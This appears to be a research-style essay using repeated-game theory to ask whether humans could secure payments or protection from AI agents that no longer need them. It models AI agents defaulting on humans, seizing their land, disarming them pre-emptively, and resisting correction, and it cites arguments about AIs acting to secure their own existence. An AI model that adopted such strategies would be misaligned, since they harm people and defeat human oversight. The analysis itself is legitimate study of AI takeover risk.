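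Companies need buyers, but AI agents can buy the goods themselves, so the AI side as a whole gains nothing by giving humans money to spend. Suppose the AI side makes 100 units of goods and gives humans enough money to buy 5. After humans spend it, the AI side has its money back and 95 units left. Without human customers, it would have had all 100. A single AI company might still want humans to have money if someone else supplied it, just as a shopkeeper benefits from pensions that the government pays.

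Human customers who own land or shares can spend money that the AI side didn't give them. Suppose they spend 20 a year from rents. The AI side earns 5 by selling them goods that cost 15 to make, but it would get the whole 20 by taking the land. Their spending is therefore not a contribution if the AI side can take the wealth that funds it.

Wealth can even make its owners a target. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the property of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and used it to find more victims. The country nearly drove out its commercial class. The merchants were useful to Portugal, but the king could do little to stop the Inquisition, which was largely independent. Usefulness protects people only from those who would bear the loss, so an AI agent might rob a human to gain a million even if other AI agents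 lost more as a result.

Foreign companies have no vote, but few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless. Salib and Goldstein attribute this to what the government would lose if the companies stopped trading or investing. But a human who lives on old savings has no future investment to withhold.

A law could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as judge or company director. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems from improving at certain tasks that humans do better. A required human signature is worth paying for only while someone enforces the requirement, so its value can't be what makes AI systems comply. Even when enforced, the requirement may cost the AI side very little. If every AI company needed one human director and anyone would do, most candidates would sign anything for a small fee.

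Humans cannot enforce an agreement by threatening to withhold data that the AI side already has, such as books a model has learned from. New data is harder to replace. An AI company that sells to humans wants to know what they like now, but only if they have money to spend. An AI system that studies people out of curiosity might still want such data, but it could learn a lot by watching them without their consent. Humans could withhold only what they kept to themselves, and each additional person would probably add less to what the AI system already knew.

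Control of chips, power stations or land gives humans leverage only while they can actually refuse access, like the landlord who could have a tenant evicted. The engineers who keep a chip factory running are in a stronger position, because seizing the building doesn't give the AI side their knowledge. (Humans who could disable the factory would have a further source of leverage, the power to impose costs, which doesn't depend on being useful.)

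| What humans offer | Could the AI side get it elsewhere? | Could the AI side take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Yes, if computing is cheap enough | Sometimes, by force |
| Goods valued for their human origin | No, if AI agents care about the origin | Sometimes, by forcing people to make them |
| Spending | Yes, other AI agents can buy the goods | Yes, if it can take the wealth |
| Reserved jobs and signatures | Not while someone enforces the rule | It can ignore a rule that nobody enforces |
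| Data | It already has copies of much of it | Yes, except what people can keep private |
| Chips, power stations and land | Yes, if it can build or find its own | Yes, unless humans can keep it out |
| Unique skills | Not until machines can match them | Not easily, if the work needs care |

The strongest candidates for what humans might still supply are skilled work and goods that AI agents value for their human origin. Neither is likely to employ everyone, and improvements in AI could make the skills obsolete.

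### Why someone useful may have no leverage

Human work can be essential without giving any single worker leverage. In the economy where machines did 95 percent of tasks, output fell to zero if everyone left, but hardly changed if one person did. An AI side that cheated one worker out of their pay would lose very little, and it could then do the same to another.

Medieval merchants faced a similar problem, which Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) analysed in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*. A ruler who wanted foreign merchants to visit his city promised to protect them and their goods. The trade was valuable to him, but at the most profitable volume of trade, losing one merchant made almost no difference to him. He could therefore rob a merchant, or let his subjects do so, and lose almost nothing.

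For example, suppose n merchants bring the ruler 2n − n²/1,000 a year. A thousand merchants bring him 1,000, which is the most he can get. If k of them leave, he loses k²/1,000 a year. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, a loss that recurs every year starting next year has a present value of 19 times the annual loss.

| Who leaves after a robbery | Annual loss to the ruler | Loss in today's terms |
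|---|---|---|
| The victim | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| The victim and ten friends | 0.121 | 2.3 |
| All 1,000 merchants | 1,000 | 19,000 |

If the victim's goods are worth 5, the ruler gains from the robbery even if the ten friends leave too. At least 17 merchants would have to leave to deter him, and at least 163 if he robbed a hundred of them at once. The merchants therefore needed a way to spread news of a robbery and act together, and Greif and his coauthors argue that merchant guilds provided it.

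An embargo makes each merchant who still trades more valuable to the ruler, so calling for one isn't enough. The first merchant to return to an empty port brings the ruler almost 2 a year, which has a present value of about 38. The ruler would be foolish to rob him of 5, so a promise to treat him well is believable. In this example, the same is true of each later merchant until 868 have returned. The embargo then costs the ruler only about 17 a year, a present value of 331, so he could profit by robbing a hundred merchants at once for 500. If all the merchants stayed away, that robbery would cost him 19,000. A guild therefore had to be able to punish members who broke its embargoes.

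German merchants who had suffered abuses in Bruges moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg in 1280. They returned two years later after Bruges made new promises, which it didn't keep. Greif and his coauthors argue that the merchants' organisation couldn't yet compel all German traders to obey it. In 1358 the Hanseatic League, an alliance of German trading towns, declared an embargo and threatened to expel permanently any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges tried to weaken the embargo by offering privileges to outsiders, but it came to terms in 1360.

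Sheilagh Ogilvie disputes this view of the guilds. In *Institutions and European Trade* (2011), she argues that they existed mainly to win monopolies for their members, and that merchants often traded safely without them. If she is right, Bruges shows that an enforced embargo could work, but not that merchants generally needed guilds to be safe.

Human workers who organised against an AI side would have to solve the same problem as the guilds. A strike would make every strikebreaker more valuable, so the AI side could credibly offer them good pay. Workers would need savings to live on and some way to discourage others from returning to work. If there were only one AI side to deal with, they would also have nowhere else to sell their work, whereas the German merchants could take their goods to another town. And if s were zero, even a strike that nobody broke would cause the AI side no loss.

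Useful workers would also have to be willing to strike for people who weren't useful. Suppose 1 percent of humans supply an entire surplus of 10, and they threaten to stop work unless the AI side pays a total of 5, split equally among all humans. Their own share would be 0.05. The AI side could instead offer them 1 to keep working while other humans get nothing. They would then receive twenty times as much, and the AI side would save 4.

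## The power to impose costs after a breach

A strike does not hurt the AI side once s is zero, but humans with nothing to sell may still be able to cut power lines, disable a chip factory or fight. A dispensable party can therefore have leverage. Eibl and Hertog argue that people in most Gulf monarchies did.

Let d be the loss per period that humans can inflict on the AI side after a breach, apart from withdrawing cooperation. An AI side that keeps the agreement still gets A + s − t in every period. One that breaks it gets A + s in the first period and A − d in every later one. Keeping the agreement pays if

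A + s − t ≥ (1 − δ)(A + s) + δ(A − d),

which reduces to

t ≤ δ(s + d).

A unit of damage therefore supports as large a transfer as a unit of surplus. With s = 10 and δ = 0.95, humans could secure a transfer of up to 9.5 just by threatening to withdraw. If they can also do damage of 5 a period, the limit rises to 14.25, more than the 10 they contribute. If s then falls to 0, the limit drops to 4.75, and only the threat of damage supports it.

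The threat works by lowering the AI side's minmax payoff from 100 to 95. The possible agreements, which had shrunk to the single point (100, 0) at s = 0, now form a triangle again, with corners at (95, 0), (100, 0) and (95, 5). A protection racket is self-enforcing in the same way, since the shopkeeper pays the gangsters only so that they don't break his windows.

Slow detection weakens this threat, as it does the threat of withdrawal. If humans take L periods to notice a breach, the limit is δ^L(s + d). With s = 0, d = 5 and δ = 0.95, increasing the delay from one period to ten lowers the limit from 4.75 to about 3.

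### Threats that humans would carry out

The formula assumes that humans keep doing damage forever. They lost nothing by withdrawing in the running example, but an attacker usually loses something, such as lives, equipment or a power supply that both sides use. Call this loss k per period, and suppose that k = 1 and s = 0. If the AI side is never going to pay again, humans get −1 per period if they keep punishing it and 0 if they stop. They would therefore stop, and the AI side can foresee this, so a threat of permanent punishment fails however large d is.

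Humans need to gain something by carrying out the threat. Suppose instead that they punish a missed payment for one period, during which the AI side pays nothing, and that the AI side then resumes paying. If humans skip the punishment, the AI side pays nothing until they carry it out. Here are the payoffs for A = 100, δ = 0.9, d = 5, t = 2 and k = 1.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Every later period |
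|---|---|---|---|
| AI side always pays | AI side: 98; humans: 2 | AI side: 98; humans: 2 | AI side: 98; humans: 2 |
| AI side misses one payment, humans punish | AI side: 100; humans: 0 | AI side: 95; humans: −1 | AI side: 98; humans: 2 |
| AI side misses one payment, humans never punish | AI side: 100; humans: 0 | AI side: 100; humans: 0 | AI side: 100; humans: 0 |

If the AI side misses a payment, it gains 2 in period 1 but gets 3 less in period 2, which counts as 2.7 in period 1, so it does better to pay. If it does miss one, humans who punish in period 2 lose 1 and restore payments worth 18, for a net gain of 17. Waiting a period would reduce that gain to 15.3, so they punish at once. They would punish at any cost k below 18. In period 3 the AI side faces the same choice as in period 1, so it resumes paying.

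A one-period punishment can protect a transfer of up to 2.37. Longer punishments protect more, but they also hurt humans for longer before payments resume. With k = 1, the longest punishment that humans would complete lasts sixteen periods and protects 4.40, close to the 4.5 that the formula gives. With k = 5, each period of punishment hurts humans as much as it hurts the AI side. Humans would then complete at most five periods, which protects 3.93. A threat that would hurt humans to carry out can thus protect most of the transfer that a threat harmless to them would, as long as both sides expect payments to resume afterwards. If neither side expects that, humans won't punish and the AI side won't pay, which is also an equilibrium.

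Renegotiation is a problem here too, because after a missed payment both sides would be better off skipping the punishment and resuming payments at once. An AI side that expected this forgiveness would miss more payments. Humans could reduce the problem with a fine, offering to cancel the punishment if the AI side pays 4.9 at the start of period 2 instead of the usual 2. The AI side would rather pay 4.9 than lose 5, and humans would rather collect the fine than forgive. Missing a payment still isn't worthwhile, because it saves the AI side 2 but adds 2.9 to its payment a period later. Humans must still be ready to punish if the AI side refuses the fine.

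Both sides may also expect humans to lose the power to do harm. If they know the last period in which humans can punish, humans won't punish in that period, because doing so would restore no payments. The AI side then has no reason to pay in the period before, and the agreement unravels just as it would if it depended on human usefulness that ended at a known date. An uncertain date is again less damaging.

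Humans might find it easier than the AI side to make believable threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses AI systems that can predict human behaviour perfectly but are themselves opaque to humans. Humans may then have an advantage, because the AI systems can verify human commitments. Such an AI side would know whether engineers had firm orders to shut down power stations after a missed payment and meant to obey, or were bluffing.

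### How much leverage humans need

In a preprint, Mohseni asks whether humans would be at least as well off as they were before AI, which is a harder test than whether the AI side would pay a given t. In his model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. The human payoff rises with the human share, but each addition is worth less than the one before. For calculations, he uses 1 − e^(−productivity × share), where productivity is how much humans can do with the resources they hold.

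Before AI, humans had all the resources and a productivity of 1, which gives a baseline payoff of 0.63. If AI raises human productivity tenfold, humans get the same payoff with a tenth of the resources.

The baseline differs from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Humans who reject a deal don't return to the world before AI. They may have to fight, or the AI may outbid them for land and energy. If this halves their former payoff, their disagreement payoff is 0.32. Bargaining guarantees them only that much, so they could freely accept an agreement that left them much worse off than if AI had never existed.

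The AI's output depends on the resources it keeps, and on whether humans get enough to keep their labour and institutions going. Its dependence is the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. Mohseni measures the human power to impose costs as a fraction of the AI's full output too. He proves that an AI that doesn't care about humans will accept an agreement that leaves them better off than before AI only if

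dependence + power to impose costs > the share humans need.

This is closely related to t ≤ δ(s + d). If the AI side is extremely patient, the largest transfer is nearly s + d. Dividing s + d by the AI side's full output, A + s, gives the left side of his condition. With A = 100 and a needed share of 0.1, the running example gives these results.

| Surplus and damage | Dependence | Power to impose costs | Sum | More than 0.1? |
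|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 20, d = 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 | Yes |
| s = 10, d = 0 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.091 | No |
| s = 10, d = 5 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.136 | Yes |
| s = 0, d = 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| s = 0, d = 15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Yes |

In the fourth row, humans can still protect a transfer of nearly 5, but transferring a tenth of the resources would take 10 from the AI side.

### Getting less than the AI would accept

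Enough leverage makes a good agreement possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mohseni uses John Nash's standard bargaining rule, under which the two sides choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement payoffs. He weights each gain by that side's bargaining power.

In the last row of the table, the AI side would give up as much as 0.15 of the resources to avoid a conflict. If the human disagreement payoff is 0.32, humans do better by accepting any share above 0.038. An AI side with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them barely more than that, well below the 0.1 they need. Mohseni finds that strong AI bargaining power can push humans below the baseline even when the AI depends on them completely.

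He also tested 16,384 combinations of values, with the human power to impose costs set to zero. Human leverage was large enough in 62 percent of them, but only 37 percent left humans above the baseline without any care from the AI. He attributes the difference to the AI's bargaining power. The percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely either outcome is.

Without leverage, humans have to rely on the AI's alignment, which in Mohseni's model is the weight the AI puts on humans' payoff. A weight of 1 would mean the AI cares only about humans. For a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power, his formula gives these required weights.

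| AI output per unit of resources | Required weight if human productivity stays at 10 | Required weight if human productivity keeps pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.73 |

The middle column rises because a more productive AI gives up more by leaving humans a tenth of the resources. The exact weights depend on the units for the two payoffs, so only the trend is informative. In the right-hand column, humans need a smaller share as they become more productive, and the required weight stays the same. Mohseni's claim that humans would eventually need near-perfect alignment therefore depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, the value of extra resources to the AI grows without limit relative to their value to humans. He accepts that the premise could be false.

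### Halting AI development, and who could do it

One penalty humans might impose is stopping AI development before the AI becomes independent. Mohseni models this as a choice between keeping today's agreement and letting a more capable AI negotiate a new one. Humans halt development if they expect the new agreement to be worse for them, even when some other agreement would leave both sides better off. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described.

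In one example, the AI's output per unit of resources rises from 2 to 100, and the cases differ in how independent it becomes and how much bargaining power it gains. If the AI doesn't care about humans, the result is a wasteful halt in 65 percent of cases. If it puts a weight of 0.8 on the human payoff, the share rises to 86 percent, because a more caring AI gives humans a better deal today and they have more to lose by going ahead. The share falls to 43 percent at a weight of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

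A binding promise would also prevent these wasteful halts, but the AI it bound might later outwit whoever enforced it. Mohseni recommends creating such commitments while humans can still halt development, because the AI would have more power over their terms later.

The people who can halt development, or withhold something the AI needs, may be a small group. In Mohseni's example, 5 percent of the population controls the AI's supply of computing, and this group needs no care from the AI until the AI is more than 92 percent independent. Everyone else needs the AI to put a weight of 0.81 on their payoff when it is half independent, and 0.96 when it is 90 percent independent. Most of this gap comes from assuming that everyone else bargains less effectively and suffers more in a conflict. If they matched the controlling group in both respects, they would need no care at half independence.

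The same problem affects d. If only a few thousand people can shut down the data centres, the AI side needs to satisfy only those people, and they might not use their power on anyone else's behalf.

Mohseni assumes that a more capable AI will depend less on humans, lose a smaller fraction of its output in a conflict, gain bargaining power and be able to hurt humans more. These assumptions are plausible, but he doesn't prove them, so the model doesn't establish that humans will lose their leverage. He also notes that the AI's dependence may continue if new tasks for humans keep appearing.

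### When AI output outgrows the threat

A threat to cause 15 in damage protects a payment of 10 equally well whether the AI side's output, A, is 100 or 1,000, because A doesn't appear in t ≤ δ(s + d). This holds even though the damage falls from 15 percent of output to 1.5 percent. How much growth in AI output hurts humans therefore depends on what they claim, such as a fixed payment or a share of output.

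Suppose humans live in a valley where the AI side could produce 10 a year. With δ = 0.95, a threat of 15 protects anything worth up to 14.25 to the AI side, including the valley. If the AI side becomes ten times as productive, it could produce 100 there, and the same threat would no longer protect the valley. By contrast, a claim to a fixed quantity of manufactured goods would become easier to protect if those goods got cheaper to make. Human claims to land and energy are therefore likely to fail before claims to medicine or machinery.

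The damage humans can do might also grow. A fault that stopped 5 percent of all data centres would cause a loss of 5 when A is 100 and 50 when A is 1,000. But a richer AI side could afford more guards and spare equipment, so humans can't count on the damage growing.

### A reason to disarm humans first

One party's power to do harm also gives the other side a reason to remove that power. Suppose humans produce a surplus of 20 each period and receive 2 of it, so the AI side would lose 18 a period without them. If they instead produce nothing and receive 2 because they are dangerous, the AI side would gain 2 a period by disarming them.

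With δ = 0.9, an endless series of these payments is worth 20 today, so the AI side would spend up to 20 to disarm humans permanently. If the attempt failed, with d = 5 and k = 1, humans would be willing to punish the AI side for up to ten periods before payments resumed, a loss of 17.6 for the AI side. If the attempt is free and replaces this period's payment, it is worth making when the chance of success is above about 44 percent. Humans who want to rely on d therefore need a power to retaliate that would survive an attack. Visible preparations could also make the AI side fear an attack and strike first, as each side does in Salib and Goldstein's conflict game.

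In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) warns that strict human control could lead AI systems to act pre-emptively to secure their existence, and he proposes giving them legal rights instead. In the discussion below the essay, he argues that AI systems' reasons for harming humans would weaken over time. In the near term, humans control much of the physical world, and the survivors of an attack would retaliate. Later, an attack would be easier but less important, because humans would rarely get in the AI systems' way. He compares humans in that future to hunter-gatherers today, who almost never interfere with anyone else's plans.

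The formula supports part of this argument. At δ = 0.9, reducing d from 5 to 0.5 lowers the most that humans could extract by threats from 4.5 to 0.45 a period, so disarming them is worth much less. A commenter on the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly suggests that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, while even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost completely safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. The most dangerous period may therefore come in between, when humans can still do serious damage and the AI side has a good chance of disarming them.

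But the AI side might also want what humans hold. If humans live on land worth 3 a period to the AI side, its motive to take that land doesn't change as d falls, and a threat of 0.5 can't protect the land. People usually kill wild animals by clearing forests, without any wish to harm them. Barnett considers this comparison but doubts that humans would suffer the same fate, because unlike animals they can negotiate and make agreements, and they might enhance their own abilities enough to remain competitive.

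A commenter on Barnett's essay argues that as war became less risky for AI systems and humans had less to offer, the best deal humans could get would eventually be a painless death. Barnett answers that AI would create so much value that even extortion wouldn't leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed. He expects humans to get at least a comfortable retirement, though he says he hasn't fully defended this view.

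His answer is more plausible if the AI wants nothing that humans have than if it wants their land and energy. Mohseni points out that humans may also want to keep the ability to correct the AI. An AI with modest goals could easily leave humans enough to live on and still resist correction. The more effective their oversight was, the more the AI would have to care about humans to accept it.

### Pledges

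Humans could ask the AI side to put up something it would lose by breaking the agreement, instead of relying on their own power to attack. Economists call this asset a hostage or a pledge, and it need not be a person. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguished commitments of this kind, which parties exchange to protect a relationship that benefits them, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage in a conflict.

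Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, recounts an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper wants to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can reassure him by confessing to something that would expose the prisoner to blackmail. In Raub's basic model, a pledge works if the person who gives it values it more than what they would gain by breaking the promise.

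In the earlier example, humans refused to teach the AI side a skill because they expected it to stop paying them 10 a period once it had learned. At δ = 0.9, ending the payments would save the AI side 100 in present value. It could reassure the humans by pledging assets worth more than 100 to it, and it would willingly do so because the deal raises its income from 105 to 140.

An AI side would have a reason to make a pledge only before it had learned the skill. After that it would gain nothing by pledging, so humans would need to secure the pledge while they were still useful or could still halt development.

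The pledge's value to the humans holding it also matters. If they could use the assets, they would have some compensation after a breach, and Raub reports that compensation strongly affects trust and cooperation in experiments. But if the assets were worth 120 to humans and the payments were worth 100, humans would be tempted to keep the pledge and give up the payments. A safer pledge is worth a lot to the AI side and little to humans. The agreement must also specify what happens if a payment fails by accident, because the AI side would be less willing to offer a valuable pledge that it could lose through bad luck.

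A hostage can fail as security because the side that gave it doesn't value it enough, or because the side holding it is unwilling to harm it. Both happened when King Stephen of England held John Marshal's young son as security for John's promise to surrender a castle, as David Friedman recounts in *The Hostage Problem*. John used the time to prepare for a siege, and when Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could have more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to carry out the threat. A copy of an AI system would be a poor hostage for the first reason, since the AI side could make another. Data centres would be better hostages if they took years to replace.

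Whoever holds the pledge must also be able to keep it from a stronger party. Suppose the AI side has pledged assets worth 200 and could save 100 by ending the payments. It would stop paying if it had more than an even chance of getting the assets back. Humans who couldn't defend a data centre might still be able to disable it before losing control of it. Its chips could be designed to stop working unless humans regularly send a new code. Humans could then enforce the pledge by withholding the code, which is easier than launching an attack. This would work only until the AI side could make its own chips or get around the code.

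Another AI could hold the pledge if humans were too weak to do so. The AI side could then bribe this holder with up to 100 to return the assets and still save money by ending the payments. A holder that gained nothing from humans would need some other reason to refuse. Mohseni concludes that once humans have lost their leverage, only another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself can enforce a law protecting them, and that in the first case it matters whether the enforcing AI cares about humans.

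## How other AI agents could enforce a claim that none of them profits from

An AI agent that held a pledge for humans would need a reason not to hand it back, and its dealings with other AI agents might provide one. The calculations so far have treated the AI side as a single player, which pays nothing if it has nothing to gain or fear from humans. But several agents that trade with one another can also punish one another, even for missing a payment to someone who is useful to none of them. Game theorists call this third-party enforcement, in which parties other than the victim punish a breach.

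### Five agents and one rule

Suppose the AI side consists of five agents that together still produce A = 100 a period without humans, or 20 each. Each agent would produce 10 of its 20 alone. The other 10, called g, comes from trade with the other four agents, at 2.5 per partner. Humans add nothing and can harm no one, so s and d are both 0.

The agents follow a rule under which each of them pays humans an amount τ at the end of each period. If one doesn't pay, the others permanently stop trading with it and with any agent that keeps trading with it.

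An agent that pays keeps g − τ from trade in every period. One that doesn't pay keeps all of g once and gets nothing from trade afterwards. With the same weights as before, 1 − δ on the first period and δ on all later ones, paying is at least as good if

g − τ ≥ (1 − δ)g + δ × 0,

which simplifies to

τ ≤ δg.

At δ = 0.9, each agent will pay up to 9 per period, so humans can receive 45. With the same humans and total output, the two-player limit, t ≤ δ(s + d), is 0.

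Each agent pays humans so that the other four will keep trading with it, and expects nothing from humans in return. A single AI side could always secure the full 100 by itself, so nobody could threaten to leave it with less. Five separate agents can secure only 10 each by working alone, or 50 in total, so the threat of losing the other 50 can support a transfer to humans. Humans are still a null player, with a Shapley value of 0.

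The agents must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Once they have shut one agent out, each of the other four has three partners and gains only 7.5 from trade, so it would no longer pay 9. It could instead trade with the excluded agent, skip its own payment and collect 10 that period before the others shut it out too. To prevent this, the rule must lower the payment to 6.5 or less after the first exclusion.

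The calculation is the same whoever receives the money. The same threat could make the agents each pay 9 to a temple or throw 9 into the sea. So a rule that pays humans is only one of many that could hold, and the agents would need some reason to settle on it. Existing property law might provide that reason if AI agents started out trading under it.

### Punishing one agent at a time

With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem also requires the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, which roughly means that each player's payoff can be varied separately. They gave an example of three players who always receive the same payoff. The theorem fails in this case because nobody can punish one player without punishing all three.

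Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, proved that the weaker condition that no two players have equivalent utilities is enough. Two players have equivalent utilities when one's payoff is the other's on a different scale, so that they always gain and lose together. Both conditions make it possible to reward and punish players separately. The others must be able to hurt both an offender and anyone who refuses to help punish the offender. If two players always gain and lose together, neither can be given a reason to punish the other.

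The five-agent example has six players, counting humans as one. Each agent can change its own payment, which moves money between itself and humans without affecting the other four agents, so the payoffs can vary in five independent ways. Stopping trade lowers the total, which adds a sixth. The example therefore meets both Fudenberg and Maskin's condition and the weaker one. If the agents are patient enough, humans could receive any total below 50.

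The result would be different if the agents were copies of one system and cared only about their combined wealth. Shutting out one copy would then hurt them all equally, so none would want to do it.

### How agents learn of a missed payment

The rule also assumes that every agent sees every payment. When they do, how patient the agents must be doesn't depend on the size of the group, as Wolitzky points out for cooperation in general. If each agent gained 10 from trade, each would pay the same amount in a group of five thousand as in a group of five.

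Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that cooperation can survive in a large group even when members see only their own dealings. What sustains it is the threat of the spreading breakdown described earlier, in which anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too. This threat doesn't protect people who have nothing to withhold, because the victim has to start the breakdown, and a pensioner who isn't paid has no trade to break off. The other agents have lost nothing and may not have noticed the missed payment, so someone has to tell them.

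A spreading breakdown is also a fragile way to enforce cooperation. Wolitzky describes work in which he and Takuo Sugaya gave each player a small, fixed chance of being someone who always cheats. If players can't recognise one another, cooperation collapses in a large enough population, however patient everyone else is. Recognising partners isn't enough if any two players rarely meet. Gossip can restore cooperation, because it lets players learn how people they haven't met have behaved.

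AI agents could probably do better than gossip by keeping a shared record of payments. Even a partial record would help. Suppose a thousand agents each gain 10 from trade, and the record covers a random 100 of them each period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, each agent would pay up to 4.7. If the record covered only ten agents, the limit would fall to 0.8, but raising δ to 0.99 would bring it back up to 5. This matches a general result reported by Wolitzky, that cooperation in large groups depends on how heavily players discount the future relative to the amount of information per player.

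Exclusion also fails if an agent can return under another name. Trading websites have this problem with human users, and one remedy is to make newcomers trade on poor terms until they have proved themselves. AI agents might be able to copy themselves and register again very easily. If τ = 5 and δ = 0.9, an entry fee of 5.6 would be enough to stop an agent from skipping a payment and coming back as a newcomer, though honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

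Victims don't always report cheating honestly. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, found that a victim may prefer to cheat in turn instead of reporting the offence. If the community shuns offenders permanently, this temptation is so strong that shunning achieves no more than the two partners could by themselves. Shunning works better when it allows for forgiveness. Humans who supply nothing wouldn't face this temptation, because they have nothing to hold back. But if a human's word were enough to get an agent shut out, that human could demand extra money by threatening a false accusation, so the agents would want receipts for what they had paid.

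### All five can stop together

The main objection to the rule is that all five agents would be better off without it. If they all stopped paying at once and kept trading, each would keep 10 from trade instead of 10 − τ. Never paying is also an equilibrium, since an agent that doesn't pay loses nothing if nobody punishes it. The folk theorem doesn't rule out a joint move to that equilibrium, because it covers departures by only one player at a time.

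Smaller groups could also leave together and keep trading among themselves. Losing trade with the agents outside the group deters them, so the largest enforceable payment is δ times the value of that trade. At δ = 0.9, the limits are as follows.

| Agents that leave together | Later gain from trade for each | Largest payment that deters them | Total for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 45 |
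| 2 | 2.5 | 6.75 | 33.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 11.25 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

These limits assume that the remaining agents would keep refusing to trade with those that left, but they might not. Once two agents have left, each of the other three has two trading partners whether it stays or joins them, but it has to pay humans only if it stays.

In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a test for whether a group's plan to break an agreement is credible. The plan is credible only if no smaller group within the first could credibly break that plan in turn. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group has a credible plan that makes all its members better off. The five agents' plan to stop paying is credible, because once nobody pays, no smaller group can get more than 10 per member. An agreement to pay humans is therefore not coalition-proof if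 the agents can choose a joint plan for the whole future.

In 1989 Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed two tests for the forgiveness problem described earlier, in which a punishment deters nobody because all the players would rather skip it. An agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players would never all prefer to switch to what it prescribes at some other point. The strong version also requires that no other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement would be better for everyone.

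Permanent exclusion fails even the weak test. Suppose τ = 5, so that each agent keeps 5 from trade and humans receive 25. If the agents shut one out and the other four go on paying 5, the excluded agent gets nothing from trade, the others keep 2.5 each and humans receive 20. All six players would be better off if the excluded agent were readmitted.

Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, solve this problem with penance, in which the offender does favours for the others for a while and gets nothing in return, and then everyone cooperates as before. They prove that if everyone can see what everyone else does, players can cooperate as much as they could if renegotiation were impossible. If players see only their own dealings, the possibility of renegotiation reduces cooperation somewhat, but the reduction is proportionally small in large communities.

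In the example, the offender could pay the other agents a fine of 8 before they resumed trading with it. Missing a payment would save it 5 but cost it 7.2 in today's terms. It would pay the fine because returning to the market is worth 50. The other four would get 2 each, so they would rather collect the fine than forgive the offence. But if all five missed a payment together, the fines they owed one another would cancel out.

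### Whether humans have a say

Whether the agreement to pay humans is renegotiation-proof depends on who has to agree to a change. If humans have to agree, the version with fines passes both tests. The total is always 100, so any change that gave all five agents more would give humans less, and humans would object.

If only the five agents have to agree, the agreement still passes the weak test, because no part of it excuses all five from paying. It fails the strong test because the agents could make another agreement, to trade without paying humans, and all five would prefer it.

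Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, study agreements that some players, the insiders, can renegotiate while outsiders have no say, such as a climate agreement between some of the world's countries. They find that insiders can't motivate outsiders by promising rewards after the next renegotiation, because the insiders would then reset the terms in their own favour. Insiders may still pay outsiders in the short term for useful actions, such as cutting emissions, but dispensable humans have nothing comparable to offer.

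Negotiating only once wouldn't necessarily help humans either. Miller and Watson show that the insiders could then choose an equilibrium that gives each outsider its lowest payoff in any equilibrium, which is 0 for humans here. Humans would therefore need a say both when the agents first adopt the rule and when they reopen it.

The agents might not be able to reopen the terms at will. Suppose that after each period there is a chance ρ that they manage to meet, end the payments permanently and readmit anyone they have shut out. An agent that misses a payment then loses its trade only until that meeting, and the limit becomes

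τ ≤ δ(1 − ρ)g.

With δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, each agent would pay up to 8.1, and payments would last ten periods on average. With ρ = 0.5, each would pay up to 4.5, and payments would last two periods on average.

The agents could promise to change the terms only with human consent. But if humans can't harm anyone, their veto matters only while the agents enforce it on one another. Five agents that can agree to stop paying can also agree to ignore the veto. The veto might still be useful as a warning, because each agent would know that a proposal to go ahead without human consent broke the rules.

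### Scapegoats and secret payments

Other agents might be able to prevent a joint breach even if humans have no say. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, start from the fact that a group can act together only if every member agrees, so one member's refusal is enough to stop it. Suppose the rule is that if all five agents stop paying at once, the other four will shut out agent 1 as if it alone had stopped, and forgive one another. Agent 1 then faces the same loss as a lone offender, so it won't join in.

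Ali and Liu prove that such schemes can support any feasible outcome that gives each player more than its minmax payoff, if the players are patient enough and no two have equivalent utilities. Under those conditions, deterring groups is no harder than deterring individuals. But the scheme has to single someone out, because if all trade stopped in response to a joint breach, all five agents would gain by resuming it together.

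Scapegoating doesn't work on five copies with the same goal, because whatever hurts one hurts them all. Ali and Liu show that players with fully aligned interests can always secure what they could get by acting as a single player. Here the copies can secure the full 100, which leaves nothing for humans.

Secret payments can have the same effect, because the other agents can compensate the scapegoat. Ali and Liu illustrate this with a firm that buys goods worth 10 each period from two suppliers, either of which could fill the whole order at no cost. In a single deal the firm keeps all 10, because it needs only one supplier. If the deal is repeated and δ is two thirds, the firm can get 4 and each supplier 3.

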